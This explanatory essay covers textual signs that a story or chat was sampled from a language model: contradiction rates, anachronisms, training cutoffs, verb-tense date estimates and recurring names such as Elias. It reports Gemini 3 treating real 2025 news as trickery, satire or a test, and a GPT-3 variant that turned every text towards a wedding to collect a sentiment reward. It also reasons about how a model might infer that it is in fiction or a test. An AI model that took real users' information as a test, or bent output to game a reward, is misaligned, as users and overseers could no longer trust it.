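Early studies of machine text relied on human readers. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021) introduced Scarecrow, a scheme for marking and labelling whatever seems wrong in a passage. Its five kinds of language error range from missing words to problems of meaning. The scheme that Li and colleagues use has nineteen types of error and doesn't include grammar at all. Their results for six of the models were:

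| Model | Average story length (words) | Contradictions found per story | Contradictions found per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6,237 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.45 |

(The last column averages each story's own rate, so it differs a little from what the other two columns would give.)

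Most of the errors were in the timeline or in details such as names, appearances and numbers. If three words make about four tokens, GPT-5 produced about one detected contradiction per 130,000 tokens, so the invented rate of one in 1,000 looks far too high for a strong model. All six models date from 2025 or earlier. *ConWriter* (2026), which presents a system for keeping long stories consistent, reports that strong models still drift, but that longer stories don't necessarily have more errors per word. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that the number of errors grows roughly in proportion to length.

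To test the automatic checker, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-235B write 200 stories with 1,000 deliberate contradictions, and the checker found 550 of them. If natural contradictions are as hard to find as planted ones, the true rates could be nearly twice those in the table. The checker also flagged 72 other passages. Some may have been false alarms, but Qwen3-235B averaged 0.27 contradictions per story in the main test, so it could easily have added about 50 unrequested ones across the 200 stories. The method also can't distinguish a mistake from a contradiction meant to set up a surprise ending.

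Two professional web novelists looked for the same planted errors and found far fewer, 14% or 17% (the paper gives both figures). They earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, so they can't have read very closely. Still, if professional writers looking for contradictions can miss most of them, an ordinary reader probably will too.

### The same test on human stories

*Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) checked human and machine text for continuity errors using the same detector, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a second pass to verify each finding. The detector flagged 14% of 207 old stories, mostly fairy tales, myths and legends. When models retold the same stories in a modern setting, it flagged 27% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's versions and 53% of GPT-4o-mini's. In a separate test with 200 fairy tales, it flagged 31% of the originals and 45% of GPT-4o's summaries.

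At face value, a flagged error is about 1.5 to 4 times as likely in a model's version as in the human original, which makes it weak evidence that a model wrote the text. A character who initially thought a human author was ten times as likely as a model would still favour the human after finding one such error.

The true ratio could be higher or lower. The benchmark treats the original stories as free of errors, so it counts all of the 14% as false alarms. If that's right, real errors in the originals are rare and the ratio is much larger. But the models had a harder task than the original writers, because they had to summarise or modernise existing stories. A fairy tale's talking horse needs an explanation once the story moves to a modern city. One summary left out the event that woke a dragon from a year-long sleep, so the dragon went straight from sleeping to chasing the prince. People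 who summarise or modernise old tales presumably make such mistakes too, so their versions would be a fairer comparison.

### Checking can be easier than writing

After GPT-4 had claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677, Zhang and colleagues asked it in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677. It correctly answered no. Across three sets of questions, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims when they were presented in isolation, and ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own.

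A generated text could start commenting on its own faults because some things are harder to write than to check. Finding the factors of a large number takes a search, while checking a proposed answer takes one multiplication. Essays pose a similar problem because they usually state their thesis before their evidence, so the model has to commit to the thesis first. The harbourmaster's annual report might announce that no ship was lost this year and then list the wrecks. Both statements are then in the context, where they are easy to compare. If the model can detect the conflict, the likely continuation changes, since a text with an obvious mistake may well go on to a correction, a joke or a character who asks what is going on.

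*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) reports a similar gap for facts, where recognising an answer can be easier than recalling it. GPT 5.4 was right about half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When given proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones.

But detecting a fault in a separate session is different from acting on it in the middle of a text. In the original session, GPT-4 usually went on defending its mistake. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this directly by placing the same error, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The measure of interest is the "blind spot":

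$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{P(\text{correct final answer}\mid\text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct final answer}\mid\text{same error in the user's message})}$$

Across 14 open models without a reasoning mode, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. At that rate, a model that recovered from 90% of the user's errors would recover from 32% of the same errors in its own reply.

Tsui attributes this mainly to post-training examples, in which the assistant almost never corrects itself. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%. A character who says "wait" in a story might have a similar effect on the model. However, Tsui tested question answering, not fiction, and base models, which have no fixed user and assistant roles, may behave differently.

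### Faults the model cannot see

Tsui's main test used errors that the models hadn't made themselves. When Tsui presented errors that models had made naturally as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The much higher figures from Zhang and colleagues come from questions chosen so that a wrong answer would lead to an easily checked claim. A natural error often comes from a gap in knowledge or reasoning, and the same gap makes the error hard to spot.

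The model is therefore most likely to detect a fault later if an unlucky draw caused it. It assigned "saddle" a low probability, so it already had the information needed to identify the word as odd. It is much less likely to detect a fault caused by a lost fact.

Checking also becomes harder as a story gets longer. A story of 20 sentences contains 190 pairs of sentences that might contradict each other, and one of 400 sentences contains 79,800. Ahuja and colleagues asked models whether a story contained a planted continuity error. On stories under 1,200 words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 76% of the time, the same as a group of undergraduates studying English. On stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, the best model was right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models probably do better, but the test showed what kinds of mistakes to expect. Models mistook a character's bluff for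 a contradiction and the magic in a fairy tale for a logical error. A generated character with the same weaknesses might miss a real contradiction, such as a town that has changed location, and take a neighbour's lie as a sign that its world isn't real.

Some faults are invisible to a character because the model hasn't learned the facts. Davidson and colleagues describe three stages as a model sees more data about something. At first it can neither produce nor check the answer, then it can only check it, and finally it can do both. Even the frontier models they tested never fully reached the last stage for winning lottery numbers. If the harbourmaster reads out the wrong numbers for a real draw, the model may be unable to detect the error, in which case he can't notice it either. Outdated facts cause a related problem. When Davidson and colleagues trained smaller models on a made-up fact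 and then on a changed version of it, the models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one as correct.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the usual training objectives would produce errors even if the training data contained none. In one of its examples, DeepSeek-V3 was told to give a date only if it knew it, and gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Anyone who sees all three answers can tell that the model is guessing, but a character can't compare them because only one ended up in the story.

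A character also can't easily check a contradiction independently. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, concludes that self-correction works in tasks where reliable external feedback is available. The harbourmaster can measure the quay to settle a contradiction about its length, but the model that wrote the contradiction will also generate his measurement.

The network may still contain a trace of the fault. In two Qwen models, Li and colleagues found that passages with contradictions had 12% and 19% higher average entropy than the text as a whole. They conclude that the model "does not err unknowingly", which seems too strong. A sentence that introduces a name, date or distance can continue in many ways, so its entropy may be high even when it contradicts nothing. Comparing the contradictory passages with correct sentences of the same kind would be a better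 test. Any signal may also be brief. Kushal Chakrabarti found that entropy rose at the first unsupported claim in a factual answer and fell by half within a single token, while the model's disagreement with a stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. Entropy may therefore have fallen again before a character could mention the error.

### Characters who notice and then drop the subject

*Situational awareness example* (Kanad Chakrabarti, 2023), a set of notes from the research programme AI Safety Camp, describes sessions with GPT-4 and code-davinci-002, an OpenAI base model. The notes report that base-model characters often comment on inconsistencies that have built up in the text, and may blurt out something like "are we in a simulation?" They tend not to discuss the question further or act on it unless the user steers them back to it.

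According to the notes, characters may fail to follow up on oddities because base models jump around, especially at high temperatures. If so, a higher temperature produces more oddities but also makes it harder for a character to follow up on them. A person who seriously concluded that the world was a simulation would probably still be talking about it a page later. When a character drops the subject at once, the remark looks more like a line that suited the moment than a conclusion the character reasoned their way to.

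Chakrabarti describes the observations as weak hunches and warns that calling the sessions experiments would suggest too much rigour. The starting prompts are also a problem. In one, two robots from Stanisław Lem's stories announce in the first line that they are simulated, so nothing they say afterwards can count as discovering it. Another starts with a lawsuit on behalf of future beings and doesn't mention simulation. In one continuation, the characters worked out that they were in a simulation and mostly argued about whether this was true. But they came from a Vernor Vinge novel. According to the notes, obscure characters like these make such conversations easier to produce, and the many stories about simulated worlds in the training data could also account for the remarks.

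### Ordinary explanations for a jump

Suppose the harbourmaster closes his office door and, in the next sentence, is standing on a ship far out at sea. For a reader, the most likely explanation is a scene break. Stories often skip time, and the blank line marking the break may have been lost when someone copied the text. The harbourmaster could try to remember going aboard, but in a generated story this test is nearly useless, because the model can write him a memory of boarding as easily as it wrote the ship. If he remembers nothing, a head injury could also explain the gap.

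The harbourmaster might also be dreaming. A dream would explain almost any jump, so it is hard to rule out. But dreams in fiction usually end, along with the strange events in them, so a hundred pages of jumps without a waking scene would make a dream less likely. A waking scene wouldn't rule out sampling, because a model that has to continue from an absurd situation can write that he woke up, just as it can turn a saddle into a desk chair.

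Contradictions from an unreliable narrator usually have a purpose. If a harbourmaster's diary says he was at home on the night of a theft, and two pages later puts him in the warehouse, readers will suspect him of the theft. If the diary describes his dog as brown and later as black, he gains nothing from the change, so it is more likely a mistake than a lie, though a human author could also have made that mistake.

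In a famous contradiction, Arthur Conan Doyle put Dr Watson's war wound in his shoulder in one Sherlock Holmes story and in his leg in another. Ahuja and colleagues cite the philosopher David Lewis, who proposed that we decide what is true in such a story by considering consistent versions that stay close to the original. In those versions Watson has a single wound. Watson is both the narrator and the man who was shot, so he has better access to the evidence than almost any character could, yet he reports both locations without comment. Conan Doyle wrote Watson's thoughts as well as his wound, so once Conan Doyle lost track of where the wound was, Watson had no way to remember.

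## Anachronisms and the training cutoff

An *anachronism* conflicts with the date of the story, whereas Watson's two wounds conflict with each other. A model can put later knowledge into an earlier setting, as when a Victorian lady takes out a mobile phone. It can also leave out knowledge that the characters should have. A model's training data contains little or nothing from after its *training cutoff*, so characters in a story set two years after the cutoff will lack knowledge of those two years unless the prompt supplies it.

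### Why a phone turns into a dream

According to Astral Codex Ten, when GPT-3 turned a story into a dream or a simulation after a stray phone appeared, it was in effect inferring why a person would have written such a scene. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, which introduces a collection of articles based on Janus's ideas, makes the more general point that a base model in effect stands in for whatever process produced the text. The context rarely contains enough information to identify that process, so several possible sources influence the prediction at once.

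A calculation with invented figures shows how quickly the balance can change. Suppose the opening of the story could belong to an ordinary historical novel, with a weight of 97%, or to a story about a dream, time travel or a simulation, with a weight of 3%. Suppose also that a phone turns up at this point in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary historical novels and in 1 of every 10 stories of the stranger kind. Once the phone is on the page, the weight of the stranger kind is

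$$\frac{0.03\times 0.1}{0.03\times 0.1+0.97\times 0.0001}\approx 0.97$$

The two weights have swapped. The model doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but training pushes its predictions towards a similar result. In stories about dreams and simulations, characters soon start asking what is wrong with their world, so such a question becomes a likely next line.

The phone appeared through a random draw by a sampling program, but that isn't among the candidate explanations. In GPT-3's training text, a phone in a Victorian scene was probably put there on purpose. The phone therefore makes the text resemble the work of an author with a plan, although no such author exists, and this leads the character to suspect that the world is artificial.

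The evidence for this account is thin. Janus's claim that mistakes are the most common trigger comes from long experience with GPT-3, and the blog gives no counts. Chakrabarti's notes repeat it as an intriguing suggestion. Resampling the same scene with a live lobster in place of the phone would help, because strangeness alone might lead a character to mention a dream.

### Modern knowledge in old prose

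Most anachronisms are harder to spot than a phone because they are in vocabulary, attitudes and background facts. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, gave GPT-4o paragraphs from books of 1905 to 1914, told it the year and asked it to continue in the same style. They trained a separate model to estimate when a passage was written. The estimates peaked in the early twentieth century for the real books and in the twenty-first for GPT-4o's continuations. Showing GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one made the match slightly worse.

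The researchers also chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One was an encyclopedia entry on Alsace, which then belonged to Germany. Another dealt with beriberi, which people then often blamed on a fungus rather than diet. In a third, from 1913, the writer imagined sunrise on the moon in rich colours, because nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. The researchers had models answer questions based on these passages, and three experts judged whether each answer could have come from 1914. Any two experts agreed only 79% of the time, and they often had to look things up before deciding.

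Comparing texts was easier. A new group of experts saw four unlabelled answers to the same question, one real and three generated, and picked the real passage 56% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They mistook GPT-4o's answer for the real one 10% of the time. They made the same mistake 30% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned on about 200 period passages.

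A character in a generated text has no genuine passage to compare it with. Suppose a ship's doctor in 1910 tells the harbourmaster, as if everyone knew it, that beriberi comes from a lack of vitamins. A reader can look up the word and find that a chemist coined it in 1912. The harbourmaster can tell only that an educated man has used a word he doesn't know. To recognise it as an anachronism, he would have to know that it would be coined two years later.

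Some of the generated answers contained a sign that the harbourmaster could recognise, a disclaimer such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", followed by the fact in question. Depending on the model, up to 20% of the outputs had one. Whoever writes such a sentence must already know the fact. If the doctor says it is not yet known that beriberi comes from a poor diet, the harbourmaster can ask how the doctor knows. A real doctor might say this about his own unpublished discovery, but he would be unlikely to make such statements about Alsace and the moon as well.

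### From too modern to too Victorian

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models are much better at period style. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 866 questions from 187 English-language texts, covering 1831 to 1930. Some questions ask for a missing phrase or a fact. Others ask for a passage that a particular kind of writer might have written, or a line of dialogue for a character in a novel.

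Most of the writing questions specify who is speaking as well as when. One question is how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to the arrival of Western education in India, and the correct answer is the one that Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian, would have given in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians themselves had taken the lead before Macaulay became involved. One of the wrong answers, taken from a British colonial report of 1882, is authentic in style but gives Macaulay the credit, contrary to Basu's view.

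To score the writing questions, a Claude model compares each answer with real passages and with wrong answers of varying quality, on a scale calibrated so that real passages average 90. Two smaller models judge the style. One estimates the date, and the other judges whether the text looks like authentic historical prose or a model's imitation, with 100 meaning it is indistinguishable from authentic prose.

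| Model | Writing in a period voice | Average error in the apparent date | Human authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 79.1 years too late | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.0 | 27.5 years too late | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 53.8 | 2.9 years too late | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 71.7 | 6.6 years too late | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 | 4.0 years too late | 23.7 |
| Talkie-1930, post-trained | 32.9 | 12.6 years too late | 32.1 |

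(Talkie-1930 is a model that its developers trained only on text from before 1931.)

The date error has almost disappeared in the newest commercial models, but their authenticity scores are still low. According to Underwood and colleagues, these models exaggerate whatever makes old prose different from modern prose. Characters say "thee" and "thou" where people of the period wouldn't have, and women become improbably pious. In a story set in 1884, exaggerated Victorian style is therefore a better sign of machine sampling than modern wording, and a reader who looks only for modern wording may find none and wrongly conclude that the text is genuine.

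Human novelists do this too, and Victorian critics called it "Wardour Street English", after a London street known for imitation antiques. Excessive quaintness is therefore mainly evidence that a text wasn't written in 1884. Fine-tuning can also remove most of this sign. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 scored 88.4 for authenticity, although it was much worse than the original model at filling in missing phrases.

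Reasoning models can usually recognise their own weak period answers. The researchers took answers that had scored below half marks, put each one next to the real passage, and asked the model that wrote it to choose between them. The models chose the real passage 71% to 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Here too, checking is easier than writing, and strong models could often explain what made their answer sound like an imitation.

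A generated character might therefore complain that everyone around him talks like characters in a bad historical novel, even though he has never heard anyone talk differently. The test also put a real passage next to the generated one, but a character in a story set in 1884 has no real page from 1884 to compare. The experts in the 2025 study found it much harder to judge without that comparison.

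### Models trained only on old text

Leaks occur partly because modern models assign higher probabilities to modern wording. *Chronologic* also measures this by comparing the probability a model gives to the real answer with those it gives to wrong ones. For missing phrases and sentences, the base version of Talkie-1930 gave the real answer the highest probability 39.5% of the time. Qwen 2.5 72B, a much larger modern model, did so 10.8% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random.

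Training a model only on old text should prevent such leaks. For their 2025 study, Underwood and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-1914, on books published between 1880 and 1914. Even without fine-tuning, the apparent dates of its continuations closely matched those of the real books, but its paragraphs made less sense than GPT-4o's.

Even these models can pick up text from after their cutoff. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They had to remove library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses that had got into the old books during scanning. They report that another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Talkie-1930 could correctly name who was US president in 1936.

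The anachronistic phrase "Digitized by Google" in a Victorian diary would surprise the diarist, but it gives a reader hardly any evidence of sampling, because scans of real Victorian diaries contain it too.

To check whether a cutoff had worked, Luo and colleagues gave their model descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, each with its year, and measured its surprise per byte of text:

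$$\text{surprise per byte}=\frac{\text{total surprise of the description}}{\ln 2\times\text{length in bytes}}$$

Dividing the surprisal by $\ln 2$ converts it to bits, and dividing by length makes long and short descriptions comparable. For the historical models, this measure rose for events after their cutoffs. For Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, it stayed fairly flat across the centuries.

A historical model is therefore unlikely to put a mobile phone in a story set in 1880, but it tends to leave out recent events when a story is set after its training cutoff. If TypewriterLM wrote a story set in 1950, the sailors in it would probably never have heard of either world war.

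### A story set after the cutoff

With a current model, the gap is shorter but has the same cause. Suppose a model whose training data ends in 2024 writes a story set in late 2026. The characters can discuss events up to 2024 and events the model invents, but they will get a real event from 2025 right only if the model could foresee it or the prompt mentions it.

The absence of recent public events is stronger evidence of sampling in some kinds of text than in others. Suppose 90% of real diaries by political reporters mention at least one real public event from the past year, and no sampled ones do. The absence of such an event is then ten times as likely in a sampled diary as in a real one. If only 20% of real diaries by newlyweds mention a public event, the ratio falls to 1.25. These figures are invented, but they show why the sign is weak in most fiction, where characters have no reason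 to discuss the news.

A novelist who finished a book in 2024 and set it in 2026 would leave the same gap. The gap therefore suggests roughly when the writer's information ended, but not whether the writer was a person or a model.

The characters can't detect the gap from inside the story. The harbourmaster would have to compare his memories with news from the real 2026, but his newspaper contains only what the model writes. He would have a better chance in a chat log, where a user or a search tool can add text from outside the model.

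### The year hidden in a verb

A base model has no calendar, but its choice of verb tense contains an estimate of the date. At Stanford University, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave models openings of the form "In [year] there" and recorded the probabilities of the next word. After "In 1960 there", a model should prefer "was", and after "In 2050 there" it should prefer "will". The assumed year $y^*$ is the first one at which the past tense loses:

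$$y^*=\min\{\,y : p_y(\text{was})+p_y(\text{were})<p_y(\text{is})+p_y(\text{are})+p_y(\text{will})\,\}$$

Across 13 base models, the year inferred from the verb differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. An earlier method, based on how well a model predicts texts of different dates, was off by 2.71 years. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose data ends in December 2023, the earlier method gave May 2019 and the verb gave 2022.

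The verb tense seems to follow the training data closely. The OLMo2 models were trained in two stages, and the assumed year moved from 2021 or 2022 after the first stage to 2023 or 2024 after the second. Counts of how often each year appeared with each tense in samples of the data from each stage shifted in the same direction.

The year a model gives when asked can differ from the year its verb tenses imply. The base models' answers varied with the wording of the question, but after fine-tuning on example dialogues, the OLMo2 models consistently answered 2023. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the fine-tuning data, the model answered 2223, but its verb tenses still implied 2022.

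Prompting had a similarly uneven effect. The researchers told a small OLMo2 model what the current year was, testing every year from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the year it was given in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its verbs matched in only 1.7% and always fell between 2019 and 2030. This model had one billion parameters and special training on instructions that contained a date, so the figures don't apply to every model. Among larger models, Qwen3.5-27B stated the given year every time and its verbs matched in 53.3% of cases, while Qwen3.5-9B's verbs matched in only 1.1%.

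A story's verb tenses could therefore conflict with its stated date. Suppose the harbourmaster dates a diary entry 3 March 2041 and mentions a breakwater that the town built six years earlier. He should write "In 2035 there was", but when the researchers told the small OLMo2 model that it was 2041, it used verb tenses that fit 2024. For a year like 2035 it would lean towards "will be", so the diary could say that the breakwater outside his window had yet to be built.

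The mismatch affects only references to years between the story's stated date and the year the model assumes it is. Characters in a story set in 2041 often mention these years because they are the recent past. A character in 1880 rarely has reason to name a year between 1881 and the 2020s, but if he does, he may use the past tense and write that there was a great storm in 1895.

No one has yet shown that this happens in full-length stories. The test used a short sentence after a one-line instruction, while a story provides many other clues to its date. Most narration is in the past tense, which would hide the problem. A character who found such a sentence could blame it on tiredness, although a person is unlikely to make the same mistake in the same direction for every year since 2024.

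### Gemini 3 and the real 2025

An Assistant in a chat log may mistake real news for fiction if the news is from after its cutoff. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model, whose pre-training data ended in 2024, accused him of trickery. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’*, Karpathy had forgotten to turn on its search tool. After he turned it on, the model read the current headlines, accepted the date and apologised.

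Search didn't always help. In early 2026, users found Gemini's written reasoning treating real search results as satire, a hypothetical scenario or a test, even when its final answer was correct.

In these cases, the model may suspect fiction everywhere, or only when something in the prompt implies a late date. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an informal research update, can't fully settle which. Its test counts how often Gemini doubts that it is really 2026 across 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026. There is no matching set of older documents, so the test can't show how the model behaves when the date is unremarkable.

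The update does trace most of the doubt to the responses used in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned the base model of Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts, changing only the source of the responses. The date confusion persisted with responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with the responses that Olmo 3's developers had used for those prompts. Responses from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 gave results similar to those from the Olmo 3 responses.

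The training cutoff may contribute to a base model's doubts about documents dated 2026, but it can't be the main cause if the same model mostly loses those doubts when it learns from different responses. In pre-training data that ends in 2024, most documents about 2026 are forecasts or fiction, so a base model might reasonably treat any document dated 2026 as one or the other.

For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, a response from Gemini or the Olmo data mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses for those prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce the confusion, and doing the reverse removed it. Deleting the 734 prompts had almost no effect, which suggests that Gemini's other responses also show the habit in a weaker form.

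The researchers made the same kind of swap for 2,327 prompts in which an automated rater flagged a response as mentioning a possible simulation. Date confusion changed no more than they would expect from swapping a similar number of prompts at random. This gives some support to the reply about late dates, because the doubt seems to have more to do with how the model handles dates than with a general suspicion about simulations.

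Gemini also may not be unusual. A reader of Google DeepMind's post ran a quick test on two of Google's open Gemma models and on Qwen3.5-27B. Disbelief about the date appeared in the Gemma models' outputs, but not much more often than in Qwen's.

### When the world has moved on

Gemini 3 correctly detected a gap between its training data and the text in front of it, but wrongly took the gap as evidence of fiction. People can use a model only after its developers have trained it, so a real conversation always takes place after the training cutoff. If the prompt in a real conversation gives the true date, the probability that the date falls after the cutoff is 1. That probability can't be higher in a test or a piece of fiction, so the likelihood ratio in favour of fiction is at most 1, and a date after the cutoff can't by itself make fiction more likely.

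The size of the gap can still be informative. A model with a 2024 cutoff will often receive prompts from 2026, but a prompt dated 2226 is almost certainly invented. Improbable news is a less reliable sign of invention. Any particular event may have seemed improbable in 2024, but some improbable events were almost certain to happen in the next two years. Someone returning from a year at an Antarctic research station should likewise expect several headlines to look absurd.

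In Washington Irving's story, Rip Van Winkle sleeps for twenty years, walks back into his village and declares his loyalty to a king who no longer rules there. He finds strangers in familiar places and wonders whether he or the world is bewitched. Everything he sees is consistent with the simpler explanation that he has been away. A character whose world doesn't match his memories should consider the same explanation before concluding that somebody invented the world.

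Gemini 3 could also have recognized that its words were sampled and still been wrong about the news. A language model was sampling the Assistant's replies, one token at a time, and it really was 2025. The three hypotheses apply to a whole text from a single source, but a chat log mixes sampled replies with messages from a person and headlines about real events. Evidence that a model is sampling the Assistant's words doesn't show that anyone made up the headlines.

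## Recurring words, names and supposedly random choices

A story about a lighthouse keeper named Elias can look machine-made to an experienced reader even if it has no loops, contradictions, anachronisms or other faults. The same model, given the same request, writes about Elias and his lighthouse again and again.

### How post-training narrows a model's choices

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI post-trained on human feedback, is an early example. When asked for a random number, the older GPT-3 answered differently each time, and even its failures varied. InstructGPT gave 63 a probability of 36%, according to Astral Codex Ten, and its other answers were usually 66. Rewording the request made it strongly favor a different number. Both models ran at the same temperature, so the difference came from the training.

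Training on human ratings raises the probability of answers that raters like, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the training reaches its goal exactly, the new probability of an answer $y$ is

$$p_{\text{new}}(y)\propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, review research on why such training narrows a model's output. One cause is that human raters prefer familiar text. Suppose the reward for familiarity is $\alpha\log p_{\text{old}}(y)$. The formula then becomes

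$$p_{\text{new}}(y)\propto p_{\text{old}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, the exponent is 3, and four answers with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% end up at 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%. This fits Janus's impression that InstructGPT behaved like a colder model than its predecessor at the same setting.

One study in the review found that answers stayed varied after training on example answers but became less varied after training on preferences between answers. After the preference training, 40% to 79% of the questions in one test set got answers that all had the same meaning.

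The reward can also favour something much narrower than familiar text. Astral Codex Ten describes an OpenAI project that rewarded GPT-3 for positive sentiment. The model learned to turn every text towards a wedding party, sometimes through a natural transition and once by inserting a section break and starting a new chapter at a wedding.

### Elias and the lighthouse

For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for a story 5,000 times each, with no instructions about its content. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words. "Lighthouse" was in 51.2% of them, "keeper" in 48.1%, "Elias" in 26.5%, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

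Sharpening a base model's existing preferences can't fully explain this, because the name Elias is rare in human writing. It appears 2.7 times per million words in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels, and 4.0 times per million in the web fiction in OLMo 3's pre-training data. A base model that had learned those frequencies well would seldom use the name. Hamilton and Mimno didn't sample any base models, so this is an inference, but it fits G. and Lindsey's finding that a post-trained Llama model settled on one favourite topic far more often than its base model did.

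The post-training data explains part of the habit. OLMo 3's post-training data included 78,958 stories, and only 3,053 of them, fewer than 4%, contained any of the eleven words. The share rose from 3.0% in the example answers to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the data for training by reward. Even so, these few stories seem to have shaped most of what the model writes. Many of the others were fan fiction or had adult content, and Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training taught the model to avoid both, which left the lighthouse as a safe choice. They haven't tested this. One test would be to remove the 3,053 stories, repeat the post-training and count how often lighthouses still appear.

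### Overused words and phrases

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,000 pieces of creative writing per model with human text. For each word or phrase, it divided the frequency in the model's output by the frequency in human writing. The table combines some of its results with ratios from Hamilton and Mimno's word counts.

| Word or pattern | Models | Times as frequent as in human text | Source |
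|---|---|---|---|
| "Elara" | Gemma 3 12B | 85,513 | Paech and colleagues |
| "shimmered" | Gemma 3 12B | 2,882 | Paech and colleagues |
| A heart hammering against ribs | Gemma 3 12B | 1,192 | Paech and colleagues |
| "Elias" | The four models above | about 900 | Hamilton and Mimno |
| "lighthouse" | The four models above | about 550 | Hamilton and Mimno |
| "baker" | The four models above | about 8 | Hamilton and Mimno |
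| "It's not X, it's Y" | Some models | 6.3 | Paech and colleagues |

*Antislop*'s ratios for single words are probably too high for judging fiction, because it compares those words with a general list of word frequencies, and words like "stammer" and "shimmer" are more common in novels than in news reports. Its ratios for phrases are fairer because it compares the phrases with human fiction from Reddit and older books from Project Gutenberg. A ratio can also be very large because the word is rare in human writing. "Elara" hardly appears there, so a few more human uses would lower its ratio a great deal.

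These ratios compare word frequencies, but a likelihood ratio for a whole text must compare the shares of texts that contain the name. Hamilton and Mimno's stories average 640 words. At 2.7 uses per million words, a 640-word passage from a human novel contains "Elias" 0.0017 times on average, so at most 0.17% of such passages contain it. The name appears in 26.5% of the generated stories, so it is at least 150 times as likely to appear in one of them as in a passage of the same length from a human novel. Most of the oddities in earlier sections are much weaker evidence for a machine over a novelist.

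That figure is for a fully open-ended request. If someone asks for a story about a harbour, human writers will also often include a lighthouse, so the word loses most of its value as evidence.

Software can also remove such habits. Plain sampling keeps every token it draws, but Paech and colleagues built a sampler that can backtrack. When an unwanted phrase appears, the sampler returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. It can suppress 8,000 phrases this way, and the finished text contains no trace of the deletions.

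A character in narrated fiction usually can't see overused wording, because it is in the narration. But some stock phrases describe events the character can observe. If the narration describes one speaker after another as talking in a voice barely above a whisper, people in the story really are whispering, and a character may wonder why. He could also notice patterns in dialogue, such as a doctor, a baker and a pilot all explaining things by saying what those things are not.

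### Names a character can hear

Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave 20 models, some of them variants of the same system, five pictures or words to work into a story, and collected the names of the characters. They measured concentration by the probability that two characters, drawn at random from a model's stories, share a name:

$$SR=\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of characters with name $i$, and $N$ is the number of named characters. Without any countermeasure, the average was 7.3%. More than a fifth of a model's characters typically had its most frequent name. Turning on a reasoning mode didn't help.

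The five most frequent generated names overlapped with the five most popular registered names only in French, where both lists included Leo. The name belonged to 16.6% of the French characters and 0.7% of registered births, so a French character named Leo has a name that is about 24 times as likely in these generated stories as in the birth register. Age complicates the comparison, since a man of seventy should look at births from the decade when he was born.

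The names that recur differ between models. Gemma 3 27B often chose Tiber in English, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite chose Elias most often in all four languages tested. Someone who knew these habits could guess that a text was sampled from a model, and which model it was.

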